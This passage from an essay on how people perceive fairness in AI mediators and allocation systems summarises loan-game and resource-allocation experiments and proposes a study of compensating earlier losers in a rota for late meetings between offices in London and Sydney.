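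The average rating of a one-sided policy also fell, from 3.05 to 2.39, once participants learned who had earned the bonus. The rating of an unbiased policy hardly moved, from 3.75 to 3.64. Anyone who surveys the parties should therefore ask both during the series and at the end. A Sydney colleague might put up with two late calls in March and resent them in May, when she sees that nobody in London has had any.

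### Staying with a system you think is unfair

Companies often treat continued use as a sign that people are satisfied. Gemalmaz and Yin (2022), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Fairness Perceptions and Retention in Repeated Interactions*, tested what makes people stay with an AI system that repeatedly makes decisions about them. In their first study, 809 people played small-business owners who could apply to a bank for a loan in up to ten rounds. Each application cost 50 coins, and an approved one brought in 100. After the first round, players could leave at any time with their remaining coins, which the researchers converted into real money.

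An AI model decided on the loans, giving each player a fixed chance of approval based on their credit score and, in one version of the game, their group (red or blue). The table adds the average profit per application, which is 100 times the chance of approval, minus the fee.

| Treatment of the player's group | Approval, high credit score | Average profit | Approval, low credit score | Average profit |
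|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the other group | 70% | 20 | 30% | −20 |
| Favoured (red) | 90% | 40 | 40% | −10 |
| Disfavoured (blue) | 50% | 0 | 20% | −30 |

After every application, players also saw how many people in each group had received loans, so they could see any bias. Yet on average, players rated the biased model about as fair as the unbiased one and stayed about as long.

That average combines two opposite reactions. Compared with players under the unbiased model, the disfavoured group gave lower fairness ratings and left 0.69 rounds earlier. The favoured group gave slightly higher ratings and stayed 0.58 rounds longer, although both of these differences could be due to chance. A mediator should therefore look at each party's ratings separately. If it averaged them, London's approval might cancel out Sydney's anger, and the mediator could miss a serious complaint.

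The effects on perceived fairness were small. Gemalmaz and Yin summed six ratings into a scale from 6 to 30, and belonging to the disfavoured group lowered the total by 0.68. People with strong claims seem to have cared more about bias. The higher a player's credit score, the further the biased model's perceived fairness fell below the unbiased model's.

Players may also have left for reasons unrelated to fairness. A blue player with a low credit score lost 30 coins per application on average, so it made sense to stop applying whatever she thought of the bank. Gemalmaz and Yin's second study separated these motives by holding each player's own chances constant and changing only how the model treated the other group. Players' willingness to stay depended mainly on their own chances. Their fairness ratings also depended on how the model treated other people, because they could infer from this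 whether they were at a disadvantage and how generous the bank was in general.

Whether people keep using a mediator may not reflect whether they think it is fair. The Sydney colleagues will probably keep joining late calls even if they think the assistant is unfair, because their jobs require it. A London colleague might agree that Sydney deserves its turn and still start skipping the 10 p.m. calls. Judged by attendance, the assistant would then look better if it always favored London.

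In the loan game, a refusal never improved a player's chances next time. A bank that approved anyone it had refused twice would have compensated them, but it would also have lent to people with low credit scores for a poor reason. The game is therefore evidence of how people react to a run of good or bad decisions, and only indirect evidence about compensation.

### What a loser makes of an explanation

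Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, tested whether people who lose out will accept a result if the procedure is explained well. The 929 participants, all in Germany, were fairly representative of the population in age, gender and education. They entered their preferences in four imaginary allocations, of work tasks, working hours, garden plots and kindergarten places. They believed an AI system was dividing these among themselves and 40 other people. In fact there was no group, and the researchers gave each person their preferred option in two allocations chosen at random and something else in the other two.

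Before hearing the result, a third of the participants received no explanation, a third read a short summary of what the AI had considered, and a third saw a long technical account with a diagram of a neural network and a table of everyone's preferences. Esch and colleagues expected the short summary to work best, particularly for people who then lost.

The outcome people received was the strongest predictor of perceived fairness, trust and willingness to use the system. People who got what they wanted rated the procedure as fairer, although everyone had seen the same procedure. The explanations had no overall effect. Esch and colleagues found strong evidence for this, using a statistical method that can distinguish evidence of no effect from a failure to detect one. They also found strong evidence that explanations helped losers no more than winners.

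This suggests that describing the mediator's algorithm may not win over the London colleagues. If people's opinions mostly follow their own results, each office will like the assistant less in weeks when the other gets its way, and a single week's ratings will mostly show who won. Alternating the calls should at least prevent one office from being unhappy every week, though the experiment didn't test that.

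The short summaries listed things like a person's qualifications and preferred way of working. They didn't include the fact that someone else had missed out last time, the kind of reason that seemed to help in Alex's case. The four allocations were also unconnected, so losing a garden plot didn't improve anyone's chance of a kindergarten place. But because each person won twice and lost twice in random order, the published data might show whether people enjoy a win more, or mind a loss more, if they lost the previous allocation.

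People also rated the AI better when they saw its task as mechanical rather than human. In ratings of how fair the result was, this difference was larger among those who had lost. Most people probably see drawing up a rota for late calls as mechanical, but not deciding how much someone suffered from last winter's calls. That may be a reason to set compensation by a simple count of late calls. However, participants judged for themselves how mechanical each task was, and people who already trust AI may be more likely to see a task as mechanical.

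### Testing compensation on the weekly call

None of these experiments compared an AI mediator that compensated an earlier loser with one that did not. Tran and colleagues came closest to the right explanation, but their four friends were imaginary and only outsiders gave ratings. Claure and colleagues had real players and a robot that helped whoever was behind, but they didn't report separate results for that policy. We can reasonably infer from their work that a mediator should tell people about earlier losses when it favours a minority, and that people may not forgive it as soon as it starts treating everyone equally. Neither study shows whether the London colleagues would accept ten Sydney calls in a row.

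Researchers could find out with groups of five people who do a paid task together at hours that are actually inconvenient for some of them. Each group would hold its first five sessions at the time that suits the majority, and the assistant would then follow one of three plans for the next five. The table uses the ratings from the weekly call, 8 for a convenient time and 3 for an inconvenient one.

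| Plan for the last five sessions | Final total, each person in the majority | Final total, each person in the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the majority's time | 80 | 30 |
| Alternate, starting with the minority's time | 65 | 45 |
| Use the minority's time | 55 | 55 |

If people judge the whole series, they should rate the third plan fairest by the end. If they mostly want equal treatment from now on, they should prefer the second. Half of the groups on each plan would see the record of earlier sessions, to separate the effect of compensating people from the effect of explaining the compensation. The researchers would need to ask both sides after every session how fair the mediator seems. They would also need to let people leave, since the loan game suggests that the people who stay aren't always the ones who approve.

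Disputes over who is right would need a separate experiment. In the studies above, people judged restaurants, help in a game, loans and kindergarten places, but they weren't asked whether a mediator may rule against the evidence because of who lost last time. Someone who is happy to let Sydney have its turn may still object if Priya has to pay for the fallen tree because Tom lost his claim to the strip of land. The *ProMediConv* benchmark for AI mediators scores each dispute by itself, so it can't show how a party that lost feels about the same mediator months later.
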